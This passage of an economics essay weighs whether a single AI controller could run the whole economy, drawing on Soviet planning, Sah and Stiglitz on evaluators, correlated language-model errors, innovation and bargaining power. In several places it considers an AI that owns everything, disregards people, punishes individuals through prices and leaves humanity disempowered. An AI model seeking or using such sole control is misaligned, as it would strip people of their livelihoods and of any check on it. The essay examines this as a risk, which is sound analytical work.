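A single AI controller would calculate much faster than Gosplan. It could trace a steel shortage through every industry, avoid contradictory plans, and replace a two-year-old harvest figure with yesterday's satellite image. It would also avoid what Gregory and Harrison call the "dictator's curse". Soviet officials knew that their superiors could reverse any decision, so they passed even trivial questions upwards, and Stalin had to decide far more than he wanted to. An AI could give each of these questions to another copy of itself.

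Loyal copies would also end the ratchet effect. Stalin could not get such loyalty even from his closest allies. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the party's campaign against disloyal managers until he became minister of heavy industry, and then he defended them.

A planner with better computers would still have to find out what people wanted. Soviet shops filled with shoes and clothes that nobody would buy while customers queued for other things. A controller of a consumer-led economy could respond to such evidence by adjusting prices, as Britain did in the Second World War when it changed the number of ration points needed for tinned food. A custodial controller, which would choose goods for people, would lack even that evidence.

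A single AI controller would also lack an independent check on its large decisions. In 1942 the economist Simon Kuznets and his colleagues at the War Production Board calculated that the American armed forces were asking for more than industry could make. After a bitter dispute, the forces cut their programme for 1943. Kuznets could contradict the generals because he did not work for them. The AI could have one copy of itself criticise another, but both would judge the plan by the same objective function.

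Competition between officials within a plan is a weak substitute for market competition. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev divided industry among more than 100 regional councils, and regional party leaders whose industries grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2011) found that growth rose in regions with a wide mix of industries but fell in specialised ones, apparently because the leaders stopped cooperating. Loyal copies of an AI would cooperate, so the AI could probably make better use of comparisons between regions. But such comparisons would not have exposed the mistake in Siberia, because the whole country was following one investment policy.

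Some of the worst harm had little to do with economics. Gregory and Harrison describe Stalin's regime as indifferent to calculation and preoccupied with punishing its enemies. But Stalin watched workers' living standards closely, because he needed their effort and feared a revolt. An AI controller with robots would have neither reason to care how people lived, so its treatment of them would depend entirely on its aims.

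### Why history is an imperfect test

No planned economy had anything like modern AI, so the Soviet record is not conclusive evidence of what a much more capable planner could do. The effects of planning are also hard to separate from those of dictatorship. The Soviet Union and China had both, along with poverty and war, while the wartime democracies planned for only a few years and kept private ownership.

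None of these states planned without market prices, either. Gregory and Harrison found markets, or something like them, throughout Stalin's economy, and peasants legally sold some of their food at whatever price they could get. Soviet planners also used foreign prices, as Mises had pointed out. From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies based prices for trade with one another on an average of recent world prices.

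## Would new ideas still be tried and bad ones dropped?

Soviet planners borrowed both prices and technology from abroad. The car factory they built at Tolyatti in the late 1960s used Italian plans and made a version of a Fiat. A single AI controlling the whole world's economy would have no other economy to borrow from, so any idea it rejected would go unused.

In a market, an inventor who is turned down by one company can try another. Chester Carlson, an American patent attorney, made the first modern photocopy in 1938, and over the next few years more than 20 companies, including IBM, turned his invention down. In 1944 a non-profit research institute agreed to develop it, and the small company that later bought a licence renamed itself Xerox.

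### One evaluator or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), explains how the number of independent decision-makers affects which projects go ahead. Everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects a good one or accepts a bad one. In what the paper calls a polyarchy, an inventor turned down by one firm can go to another. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both a lower and a higher bureau accept it.

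Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator accepts a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If either of two independent evaluators can approve a project, 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones go ahead, because both reject a good project with probability only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both must approve, 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones go ahead. But two copies of an evaluator that make identical mistakes always give the same answer, so they accept 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones under either rule.

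The table shows the results for 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, where each bad project loses 1. The last row is for a small committee, a case that *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added later.

| Who has to approve | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total gain if a good project gains 1 | Total gain if a good project gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
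| One evaluator, or identical copies | 80 | 30 | 50 | 770 |
| Either of two | 96 | 51 | 45 | 909 |
| Both of two | 64 | 9 | 55 | 631 |
| At least two of three | 89.6 | 21.6 | 68 | 874 |

With these probabilities, letting either evaluator approve a project is better than requiring both only if a good project gains more than about 1.31 times what a bad one loses. Inventions often meet that condition, because a company can abandon a failed photocopier after the prototype, while a successful one may earn money for decades. Requiring more approvals makes sense when a bad project could kill people, as an unsafe drug could.

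With two independent evaluators, the rule can be to build a project if either approves it or only if both do. Identical copies of an AI would make the same judgments, and their average result would be exactly halfway between those of the two rules, whatever the probabilities. One of the rules would therefore do better than the copies, unless all three tied (and leaving out the cost of a second evaluation). A single controller could adopt either rule. For example, it could tell its copies to build anything that one of them approved. But the rule would make no difference unless the copies sometimes disagreed.

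In an earlier version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) also let the evaluators choose how strict to be. Firms in a polyarchy are stricter, because each knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. In an example where good and bad projects have equal stakes, the polyarchy then earns more whenever fewer than half of the ideas are good, as is probably the case for new ideas in general. A large enough group of strict evaluators can still find most of the good ideas. Ten independent investors who each accept 30 per cent of good ideas and 5 per cent of bad ones will together back 97 per cent of the good and 40 per cent of the bad.

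### Copies that make the same mistakes

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), firms that all use one algorithm can hire weaker candidates on average, even if the algorithm judges each applicant more accurately than the firms would have separately. An applicant whom the algorithm undervalues gets no second opinion, and the same could happen to a new business or song. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from monoculture in one kind of hiring market and concludes that it is not grave there.

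Language models make similar mistakes even when different companies build them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from earlier research.

If *r* is the correlation between two evaluators' mistakes about good projects, the chance that at least one of them accepts a good project is

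0.8 + 0.16(1 − *r*).

At a correlation of 0.2, this is about 93 per cent. At 0.77 it is about 84 per cent, so the second evaluator adds very little.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. Better models might therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder for another AI to catch.

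*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas in a market the one firm that is right can go ahead without the others and show that it was right.

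Copies of a single model would presumably have even more in common than these models do. Randomness in how the copies generate text can make their answers differ, but it doesn't give them different information.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the best case for a single system, which is that it could contain many different evaluators. In simulated hiring, firms that shared a system combining the estimates of several algorithms did best, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse. The combined system used as many independent estimates as the separate firms did but combined them more efficiently.

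A single controller could do the same by training evaluators on different data and giving them different experience. But this conflicts with Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal, which is to delete each one before experience changes its values. Deleting them would also remove the differences that make a second opinion useful. To preserve those differences, the controller would have to tolerate evaluators it considered usually wrong.

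### Turning down a good invention

A company may also recognise a good idea and still refuse it. Suppose an invention costs 50 and would raise an industry's profit from 60 to 100. A monopolist who already earns the 60 would gain only 40, so he would decline, while a newcomer who could take over the industry would gain the whole 100 and would invest. Economists call this the replacement effect, because most of the monopolist's new profit would only replace his old profit. The American economist Kenneth Arrow described it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

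A controller that ran the economy for profit would decline too, and there would be no newcomer. But the effect disappears if the controller values the whole gain to society. Suppose a pump costs $60 to make, and people buy 100 − *p* pumps a day at a price of *p* dollars. An invention would cut the cost to $50.

- A monopolist charges $80 before the invention, sells 20 pumps and earns $400 a day. Afterwards he charges $75, sells 25 and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 a day to him.
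- If several firms compete, they sell 40 pumps at $60. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 a pump and earn $400 a day.
- A controller that supplied pumps at cost would save its 40 existing customers $10 each. It could also supply another 10 people, whose total gain would be $50. The invention would be worth $450 a day to a controller that counted all this.

If the invention cost the equivalent of $300 a day, everyone but the monopolist would go ahead with it, but at $425 only the controller would.

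Arrow thought that private firms would do too little research. Research is risky, and its results are hard to sell because buyers can't judge information until they have it, and then they don't need to pay for it. Charging for a discovery also discourages people from using it, even though another user costs society almost nothing. Arrow concluded that the best amount of research would require funding from the government or some other body that didn't have to make a profit. A well-meaning controller would be such a body, and it could give every discovery to every factory for free.

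Joseph Schumpeter thought that companies innovate to gain a temporary monopoly (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*). He concluded that too much competition is bad for innovation, because companies couldn't earn back the cost of research if rivals copied every invention at once. A single AI that controlled the whole economy would have no rivals to copy its inventions.

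Economists have also found reasons why a monopolist might innovate more than a newcomer. Griffith and Van Reenen describe one such argument, by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 with an invention, but if a newcomer got it, the two would share the industry, with the newcomer earning 70 and the monopolist 10. The monopolist would then pay up to 90 for the invention, and the newcomer at most 70. But the monopolist invests only because somebody else might, and a single controller would face no such threat.

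Arrow's comparison also concerns cheaper ways to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can be reversed for new products. In its model, a monopolist who sells both the old product and the new one can set their prices together, and has more reason than a newcomer to introduce the new one if its quality is higher.

The replacement effect is therefore a weak argument against a controller that wants people to be well off. It does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which would adopt any method that made more paperclips from the same resources.

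### Competition and patents

These theories give opposite answers. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, examined 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited, and measured competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation rose as margins fell to about 5 per cent, then declined as margins fell further. On their fitted curve, an industry with margins of 13 per cent has less than a third as many weighted patents as one at the peak.

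On one account, firms of equal ability innovate to escape competition. But a firm that has fallen behind earns little anyway, and stiff competition reduces what it could earn by catching up, so it may stop trying.

High profit margins might result from innovation rather than cause it, since an inventor can often charge more. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market. They found the same inverted U, with innovation highest at moderate levels of competition.

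Later research is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen, one of whom worked on the original study, think the pattern has held up reasonably well and competition helps innovation more often than it harms it. They also cite conflicting results. Hashmi (2013) found that more competition was associated with less innovation in American data, and Kang (2020) found that members of American cartels innovated more while the cartels lasted.

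None of this shows what would happen under a single owner with no competition. Even the least competitive British industry had customers who could buy something else and foreign firms that might enter. Loyal copies also wouldn't respond to profit margins.

### Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the best evidence that a monopoly can invent. It was the research arm of the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954. As Schumpeter would have predicted, Bell's secure income let it pay for research that might take decades to be useful.

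But Bell also held back inventions that threatened its business. In the 1930s one of its engineers, Clarence Hickman, built a telephone answering machine that used magnetic recording. According to the historian Mark Clark, Bell's managers suppressed the work, partly because they feared that people would make fewer calls if somebody might be recording them.

In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. It had to license all its existing patents without charge, including those that had nothing to do with telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later innovation based on Bell's patents with innovation based on closely matched patents from other companies, and found that the decree led to a lasting increase. An earlier version (2017) put the increase at 17 per cent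 and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturing company, so an outsider with a better telephone exchange had few possible customers. Free access to knowledge did not help much where one organisation decided which products to use.

A single controller could go further than the decree and let all of its copies use every discovery. But the companies that built on Bell's patents had their own money and their own ideas about what to make, and they didn't need Bell's approval.

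### Inventions in socialist economies

János Kornai, the economist who explained why planned economies had shortages, listed breakthrough products and the economic system that introduced each one. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, he concludes that capitalist economies produced every revolutionary product for civilian use, while socialist economies produced at most new military ones.

Such a list depends on what its compiler counts as revolutionary. The capitalist countries also included nearly all of the richest ones, which could spend more on research and had more customers for new goods. And a list of products credits whoever first brought an invention to market, who is not always the inventor. For instance, the chemist Otto Wichterle made the first good soft contact lenses at home in Czechoslovakia in 1961, after the government stopped supporting the work, using a machine he had built from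 a toy construction set. An American company, Bausch & Lomb, made them a commercial success ten years later.

The contrast between Soviet civilian and military products is harder to explain by poverty. Weapons designers had to match the United States, and a bad weapon might have lost a war, while shoe factories had no rival they had to match.

The American economist Joseph Berliner, in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, looked inside the factories for the obstacles to innovation. He relied on published Soviet material rather than a statistical study of individual firms. Cocks (1978), who quotes him, lists prices, decision rules and incentives among the obstacles. Berliner also blamed the separation of research institutes from the factories that were supposed to use their inventions.

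Suppose a factory has a target of 100 machines a month, and its manager gets a bonus for each month it meets that target. A new method would cut output to 50 for two months while workers changed the equipment, and then raise it to 110. Output in the first year would be 1,200, the same as before. The manager would lose two bonuses, and his superiors would probably raise his target to 110 in the second year. He would therefore have no reason to adopt the method, although the country would gain from it every year afterwards.

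A loyal AI would adopt the innovation. The same system could also design a product and run the factory, so much of what Berliner described has little bearing on a single controller. Wichterle's difficulty is more relevant, because it began when officials misjudged his research, which an AI can also do.

### Running rival experiments on purpose

A controller that allowed for its own errors could fund several approaches to the same problem. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. He added that each decision about what to try next should use all available information, so research teams would have to share more than competing firms normally do.

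Governments have successfully funded competing approaches to the same problem. When the United States began to build an atomic bomb in 1942, nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material. The government paid for several methods at once and ended up with both uranium and plutonium bombs.

A controller with automated laboratories could do this in every field. It could also tell every laboratory about each failed experiment, whereas companies often keep their failures secret and leave their rivals to repeat them. But having laboratories work from different assumptions matters much more than having many of them. If ten approaches each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they will fail together.

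A central buyer may also be unwilling to pay for alternatives. C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies hoping to sell the army a new aircraft built prototypes with their own money. The army flew them against one another and gave the winner a production contract. Later, when a new model could cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, the air force usually chose between drawings instead, and the competition ended with that choice. The companies' estimates tended to be too optimistic, and the air force tended to prefer the most optimistic.

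Developing two aircraft looks wasteful to a buyer who is confident about which is better. A single controller would have the same reason to save resources, and the more it trusted its forecasts, the fewer alternatives it would fund. In a market, a company that disagrees with a forecast can fund the alternative itself.

### How would a mistake come to light?

A factory that makes useless pumps will soon have a yard full of them, but a controller that refuses to make a good pump will see no sign of its mistake. IBM could find out that it had been wrong about photocopying because another company, Xerox, put its first successful office copier on sale in 1959. If IBM had been the only company in the world, there would have been no copier to reveal the mistake.

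A controller could measure such mistakes more systematically than any market does by trying a random sample of the ideas it had rejected. Suppose it judges 1,000 good ideas and 1,000 bad ones, again approving them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. It will reject about 200 good ideas and 700 bad ones. If it tries 90 of these 900 at random, it can expect about 20 to succeed, and it can then estimate how many good ideas it is missing.

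This method works best for ideas that prove themselves quickly. Photocopying took 21 years from Carlson's first copy to a successful product, so a controller that gave each idea five years would have recorded it as a failure and taken that as confirmation of its original decision. Random trials are also hard to use for decisions that affect everybody, such as which energy system to build for the whole world. The controller could try different policies in different regions, but it would have to leave some people with the policy it thought worse.

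A single controller would also have difficulty giving up on bad plans. A company that runs out of money has to stop, even if its managers still believe in the plan. Griffith and Van Reenen describe how competition raises productivity as inefficient firms shrink or close and better ones grow. A controller could decide in advance to close any project that missed its targets, but it could later reverse that decision, much as socialist governments kept rescuing state firms.

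Suppose a controller is 99 per cent sure that a plan is good, and that a bad year is four times more likely if the plan is bad than if it is good. After one bad year the controller should still be 96 per cent sure, and it would think the plan more likely bad than good only after four bad years in a row. An investor who started at 50 per cent would fall to 20 per cent after the first bad year and put his money somewhere else. The controller's patience is sensible if its initial confidence was justified, but if it wasn't, nobody else's doubts would stop the plan.

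Mistakes may also pass from one generation of decision-makers to the next. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose them, because each person's good or bad judgement affects more appointments. Similarly, if a controller designed its own successor, any fault in its judgement would also affect that design.

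People could still complain, and in a consumer-led economy they could also refuse to buy what the controller made, but they could not make something better themselves. To prove the controller wrong about an idea it had rejected, someone would need materials, machines and time that the controller could not take back, which would mean the controller no longer owned everything.

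## What would people gain and lose?

A controller could solve every problem that Mises and Hayek raised, waste nothing, and still leave most people with very little. An economy can be efficient no matter how unequally it divides its output, so people's gains and losses would depend on who receives the output as well as how much there is.

### Three lamps

Three people each want one lamp, which they value at $10, $8 and $6. A lamp costs $4 to make, so the largest possible total gain is $6 + $4 + $2 = $12.

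A seller who has to charge everybody the same price would make a profit of $6 by charging $10, $8 by charging $8, and $6 by charging $6. He therefore charges $8 and sells two lamps. The $10 buyer gains $2 and the $8 buyer breaks even. The $6 buyer goes without, although he would have paid $2 more than his lamp cost to make, so that $2 gain is lost.

A seller who knew every valuation could charge each buyer exactly that much. Economists call this perfect price discrimination.

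| | Lamps sold | Seller gains | Buyers gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $8 | 2 | $8 | $2 | $2 |
| Each buyer pays what the lamp is worth to him | 3 | $12 | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone pays the cost, $4 | 3 | $0 | $12 | $0 |

Perfect information ends the waste, but the seller takes the whole gain, including the $2 that the buyers used to have. Charging everyone $4 is just as efficient and gives the whole gain to the buyers.

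In a market, other sellers limit this kind of pricing. If another seller can make the lamp for $4, he can offer it to the $10 buyer for $9, and the first seller will have to charge less, however much he knows about his customers. A single controller would have no rival to force its prices down.

Taking the whole gain can also create a new kind of waste. A fourth person has no use for a lamp now, but if she did $2 worth of work to build a desk, a lamp would be worth $9 to her. After the cost of the lamp and the desk, she and the seller could gain $3 between them. But if she expects him to charge her $9, she won't build the desk, because she would lose the $2. A controller that wanted her to build it would have to promise her a lower price, and she would have to believe the promise.

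### One employer, one landlord

The rival lamp maker gives the buyers an outside option, something to fall back on after refusing an offer. Workers need outside options too. Let a worker and an employer produce $100 a day together. Without an agreement, the employer would make *e* dollars and the worker *w* dollars. If they split equally whatever they gain by agreeing, as in a well-known solution by the mathematician John Nash, her wage is

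(100 − *e* + *w*)/2.

Suppose a worker and her employer can make $100 a day together, and they split equally whatever this adds to what they could make apart. If the employer would make $20 without her and she could earn $60 elsewhere, her wage is $70. If there is no other employer and she has no other income, it falls to $40. If the employer also gets a robot that would make him $95 a day in her place, it falls to $2.50. A single controller with good robots would both take away her alternatives and have an excellent replacement for her. It also might not split the gains equally, since it could make one offer and refuse to negotiate.

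A woman who quarrels with her boss today may lose her job, but her landlord and grocer will still deal with her. If one organisation is employer, landlord and grocer, it can take away her job, home and food with one decision. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) quotes Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means slow starvation. The book also argues that control over economic means gives a planner power over every other purpose. A church needs a building and a newspaper needs paper, so whoever allocates buildings and paper decides which churches and newspapers there will be.

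The Soviet state was nearly the only industrial employer in the 1930s, yet workers changed jobs often because managers were short of labour and competed for it. In 1940 the government made it a crime to leave a job without permission, and the law lasted until 1956. Workers had some choice because managers put their own factories' needs ahead of the plan. Copies of an AI that all had the same aims would not compete with one another for workers.

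Defenders of planning can reply that many workers in market economies already have poor alternatives to their current jobs. In *Max*, the legal scholar Edward Parson (2020) imagines an economy, run with the help of an AI, that has far fewer jobs but gives everyone an acceptable income without one. Losing a job would no longer be a catastrophe, so employers would have to make work attractive enough for people to choose it. He notes that current labour markets set no such limit on how miserable a worker can be.

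People in Parson's economy might well be freer than many workers are now, but their guaranteed income protects them only if their employer can't take it away. A democratic state can guarantee that income in Parson's economy. If a single AI controlled the whole economy, the AI offering people work would also pay the income they would live on if they refused.

### The case for Max

Parson's thought experiment is also the most careful argument that an AI could direct an economy better than markets do. He calls the AI Max and assumes it has unlimited computing power but limited data. People still choose what to consume, partly because Max needs to learn from their choices and partly because Parson thinks the freedom to choose matters in itself. He considers three designs.

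- "Quantity Max" tells every firm what it will receive and what it must deliver, as Soviet planners did. Parson rejects it because human managers could still cut quality or skim off supplies, and because it would take away too much liberty.
- "Price Max" sets the price of everything and lets firms decide what to do at those prices, much as Lange proposed.
- "Pigovian Max" lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction.

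He prefers Pigovian Max, which would apply Pigou's remedy for externalities throughout the economy. Fuel would cost more, and teachers and nurses would earn more. Customers would see the adjustment before deciding to buy, as with a sales tax. Max would use scientific evidence to calculate the damage, so false beliefs about the climate or vaccines would not affect prices.

Max could also deal with monopolies. In some industries, such as water supply, one large firm costs less to run than several smaller ones. Max would let that firm stay large but take away the extra profit from its market power. Companies would then have little reason to spend money on keeping rivals out.

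The most original part of the case concerns taxes. If competing sellers offer the lamps in the earlier example for $4, an ordinary tax of $3 raises the price to $7. The buyers who value a lamp at $10 and $8 still buy, which raises $6 in tax, but the buyer who values one at $6 drops out. If Max knew how much each buyer valued a lamp, it could instead take half of each buyer's gain by charging $7, $6 and $5. That also raises $6, but all three buyers get lamps, and their combined gain after tax is $6 instead of $4. Max could also reduce inequality by charging poor buyers less and paying poor sellers more.

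These benefits would be large, because governments now discourage a great deal of useful trade when they raise money. But Max can collect such a tax only if it knows what each lamp is worth to each person, and people who understood the system would have good reason to pretend they value lamps less than they do.

Parson's argument also gives less support to a single controller than his subtitle, *Could AI Run the Economy Better Than Markets?*, might suggest. He set out to replace markets, but his design depends on them. Pigovian Max starts from prices that separate buyers and sellers have agreed, because Parson doubts that Max could easily get the same information otherwise. If Max owned all the firms, it would have no such prices to correct. Parson's paper makes a strong case for an AI that adjusts the terms of trade, but most of the benefits he expects don't require that AI to own anything.

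### From unhappy workers to unpopular beliefs

Parson describes how his invention, Max, could go wrong. He considers letting it treat misery at work as an externality and charge firms an "unhappy worker tax", which many people would like. But people harm one another in countless other ways, and somebody would soon want Max to charge for private vices, a bad temper, an unpopular religion or a strange appearance. Because Max sets a separate price for each person, it could punish someone by slightly raising the price of everything he buys and lowering the price of everything he sells, which Parson calls "individualized tyranny".

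Markets also penalise people for their looks and beliefs. A shopkeeper may refuse to hire somebody whose religion he dislikes, but the shopkeeper next door may not share his prejudice. Parson's Max would need exclusive authority over the transactions it adjusted, because its corrections would fail if people could trade on a black market. So nobody could escape its penalties by dealing with someone else.

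Max could try to help a drinker by making each drink in an evening more expensive than the last and putting the extra money into the drinker's pension. Whether this is help or bossiness depends on what the drinker would want on reflection, so Max would need a good model of that. Parson suggests giving everyone a personal AI, "Mini-Max", which would learn its owner's considered wishes and pass on only the part needed for economic decisions.

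Someone would still have to decide how to add up the welfare of different people. Parson thinks four numbers might be nearly enough to do this: how much to favour the worse off, how much to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how much to value consumption relative to things like a clean environment. Voters or a legislature could choose these numbers.

Four numbers sound manageable, but small changes in them have large effects. One common rule weights each person's gains by

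(1/*income*)^*η*,

where *η* is the aversion to inequality. A project might give $40 to each of a thousand people who earn $100,000 and take $10 from each of a thousand people who earn $20,000. If *η* is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and the project goes ahead. If *η* is 1, a dollar counts five times as much for the poorer group, so its loss outweighs the other group's gain and the project stops. The discount rate matters even more. A flood that will do $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $370,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but as only about $7,600 at 5 per cent.

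Whoever chose these numbers would have more economic power than any monopolist. Parson finds it ironic that Max is supposed to stop companies from seeking unearned profits, when the chance to influence Max would be worth more than all those profits combined. Letting the public set only four broad numbers would make it harder to slip in favours for particular firms. But many technical steps lie between the numbers and the final prices, and somebody could interfere at any of them with few people noticing.

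The people best placed to interfere would be those who were already rich and powerful when the system was built. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) makes a related point about AI in general in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*. He thinks its harmful effects would probably have been limited if it had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strict antitrust policy. He expects the damage to be worse now because a handful of billionaires have enormous wealth and political influence.

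### Twenty times the output

Much of this might seem unimportant if AI made the economy vastly larger. If output grew twentyfold and the controller wasted half of it, there would still be ten times as much as now. On that view, the dispute over prices is about whether people will be ten or 20 times richer. Carvalho fears that AI companies could absorb much of the economy, but accepts that AI might create a superabundant world with unprecedented human freedom.

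The arithmetic is right, and it shows that inefficiency alone need not make people poorer than they are today. But that conclusion depends on people continuing to receive the output. The table uses invented shares and counts what people receive now as 1.

| Controller | Useful output | Share that most people receive | What most people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes half, wants people to do well | 10 | 80% | 8 |
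| Wastes nothing, serves a small group | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Wastes nothing, indifferent to people | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

If output were 20 times today's, most people could be twice as well off as now even if a small group took nine-tenths of it. The abundance argument therefore holds even with very unequal shares. But it fails if the controller is indifferent to people, because such a controller would have no reason to give them even the 5 per cent of output they need to be as well off as they are today.

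Averages also don't show which goods stay scarce. Parson points out that people want some goods because few others can have them, and no technology can give everyone the house with the best view. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a more serious possibility, that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a household might earn $50,000 a year and spend $8,000 of it on food. If its income tripled to $150,000, but farmland became so valuable for solar panels that food cost 20 times as much, films would probably cost the household almost nothing, but the food it used to buy would cost $160,000 a year, more than its whole income.

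A single controller wouldn't bid for the land, but if its plan placed no value on feeding people, its shadow prices would still lead it to use the fields for solar panels.

People might instead earn a living by selling services to one another. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, suggested that some services would stay scarce because customers might prefer a human ballerina or barista even if a machine could do the job. Patel objected that people would also buy things from the machines, while the machines would not buy coffee from people. If people spend 60 per cent of their money on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods, only about $8 of every $100 is still circulating among them after five rounds of spending.

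The leak matters less if people own part of the machine economy or receive some of its income. Imas is wary of forecasts in either direction. He says the economist David Ricardo came to fear, around 1820, that machines would leave everybody unemployed. Machines took over the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but people then spent their savings on services, which created new jobs. Under a single controller, however, people would own none of the machines, and even the barista would need beans from the controller. A singer would depend on the controller less, since she needs only her voice and a place to perform.

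### Why rulers have needed people

People have rarely had to rely on the kindness of those in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways people keep economies and governments working for them. They vote, strike, boycott and refuse jobs in industries they dislike. They also have influence without trying, because neither economies nor governments work unless people take part. In the United States, for example, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent of output.

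Governments depend on people in the same way. They have needed workers and taxpayers for revenue and soldiers for defense, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later. If AI supplied the work, the revenue and the weapons, people would have only votes and strikes to make governments serve their interests, and strikes would put no pressure on employers that didn't need their labor.

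People could live well while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. It calls the outcome absolute disempowerment if they can no longer meet their basic needs. Several Gulf states are a partial precedent for the milder outcome, since their governments live mainly on oil revenue and give citizens generous benefits but little political say. The precedent is only partial because even these states depend on millions of workers. Norway also has vast oil revenue but remains a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil in 1969. That suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's independence from taxpayers if they are in place first.

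In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) explains why AI may reverse a long trend of technology making human brains more useful. Motors replaced muscles, electric circuits carried information quickly over long distances, and in the twentieth century a growing share of people worked with information in large organisations. Myerson thinks that this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace the same people. Anyone who did a job from home during the pandemic was receiving digital information, applying experience to it and sending digital information back, and AI could in principle learn to do that from enough examples. The remaining jobs would mostly involve taking care of things in person.

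Large companies and government departments would then cost less to run and need fewer people at the top. Myerson expects larger organisations run by fewer people, which is a step towards a single controller but still far from one. He is also not reassured by the standard argument that the winners from new technology gain more than the losers lose. Even if that is true, it is little comfort unless the winners compensate the losers. He suggests a tax on AI to pay for education, because people will have less reason to train for work that AI can do.

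Myerson's main concern is power, and his remedy is to strengthen local political institutions, which he had already defended on other grounds. In *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (2021), he calls autonomously elected local governments the essential elements of civil society. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), he traces property rights to recognition by communities and local leaders, which is older than any state. A state with a large territory needs agents who expect its leaders to reward them for putting the state above their local connections. It also needs people to invest, which they will do only if they have local roots and trust the state to protect what they build.

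Ordinary rulers have two reasons to keep their promises. If they cheat their agents, the agents may stop serving them, and if they seize what investors have built, nobody will build any more. A single controller would have neither reason, because its agents would be copies that needed no reward and it would already own all the machines, so it would not need investors' confidence. It could break its promise to the woman who built a desk for her lamp without putting its own plans at risk.

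Local government could restrain an AI that controlled the whole economy only if towns had something the AI needed or could not take. A town council that could only pass resolutions would make little difference. A town that owned its power station could refuse to sell electricity, but then the AI would not control the whole economy.

### What the AI is trying to do

A controller that sought human welfare would need most of the knowledge Hayek described. It would have to find out what people wanted, notice when they changed their minds, and offer them things they had never thought of. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious goal. He suggested that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Such an AI would have to predict what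 people would choose if they had knowledge that nobody has yet.

An AI that ran the economy for people's welfare would also face a problem that more knowledge could not solve. Many people want to run their own lives, and the AI would fail to satisfy that wish even if it correctly guessed all their others. It might therefore give back some of its control by letting people own workshops and make things it thought pointless. If it knew exactly what was good for people, it might decide not to be the single controller at all.

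A controller indifferent to what people want would have a much easier task. In the copper example, the value of a tonne depended on what people would pay for motors and pipe. A paperclip maximiser could measure that value in its own factories. It would not need surveys, auctions or honest answers from people, and it would not have to guess whether they would like a new product such as the Walkman.

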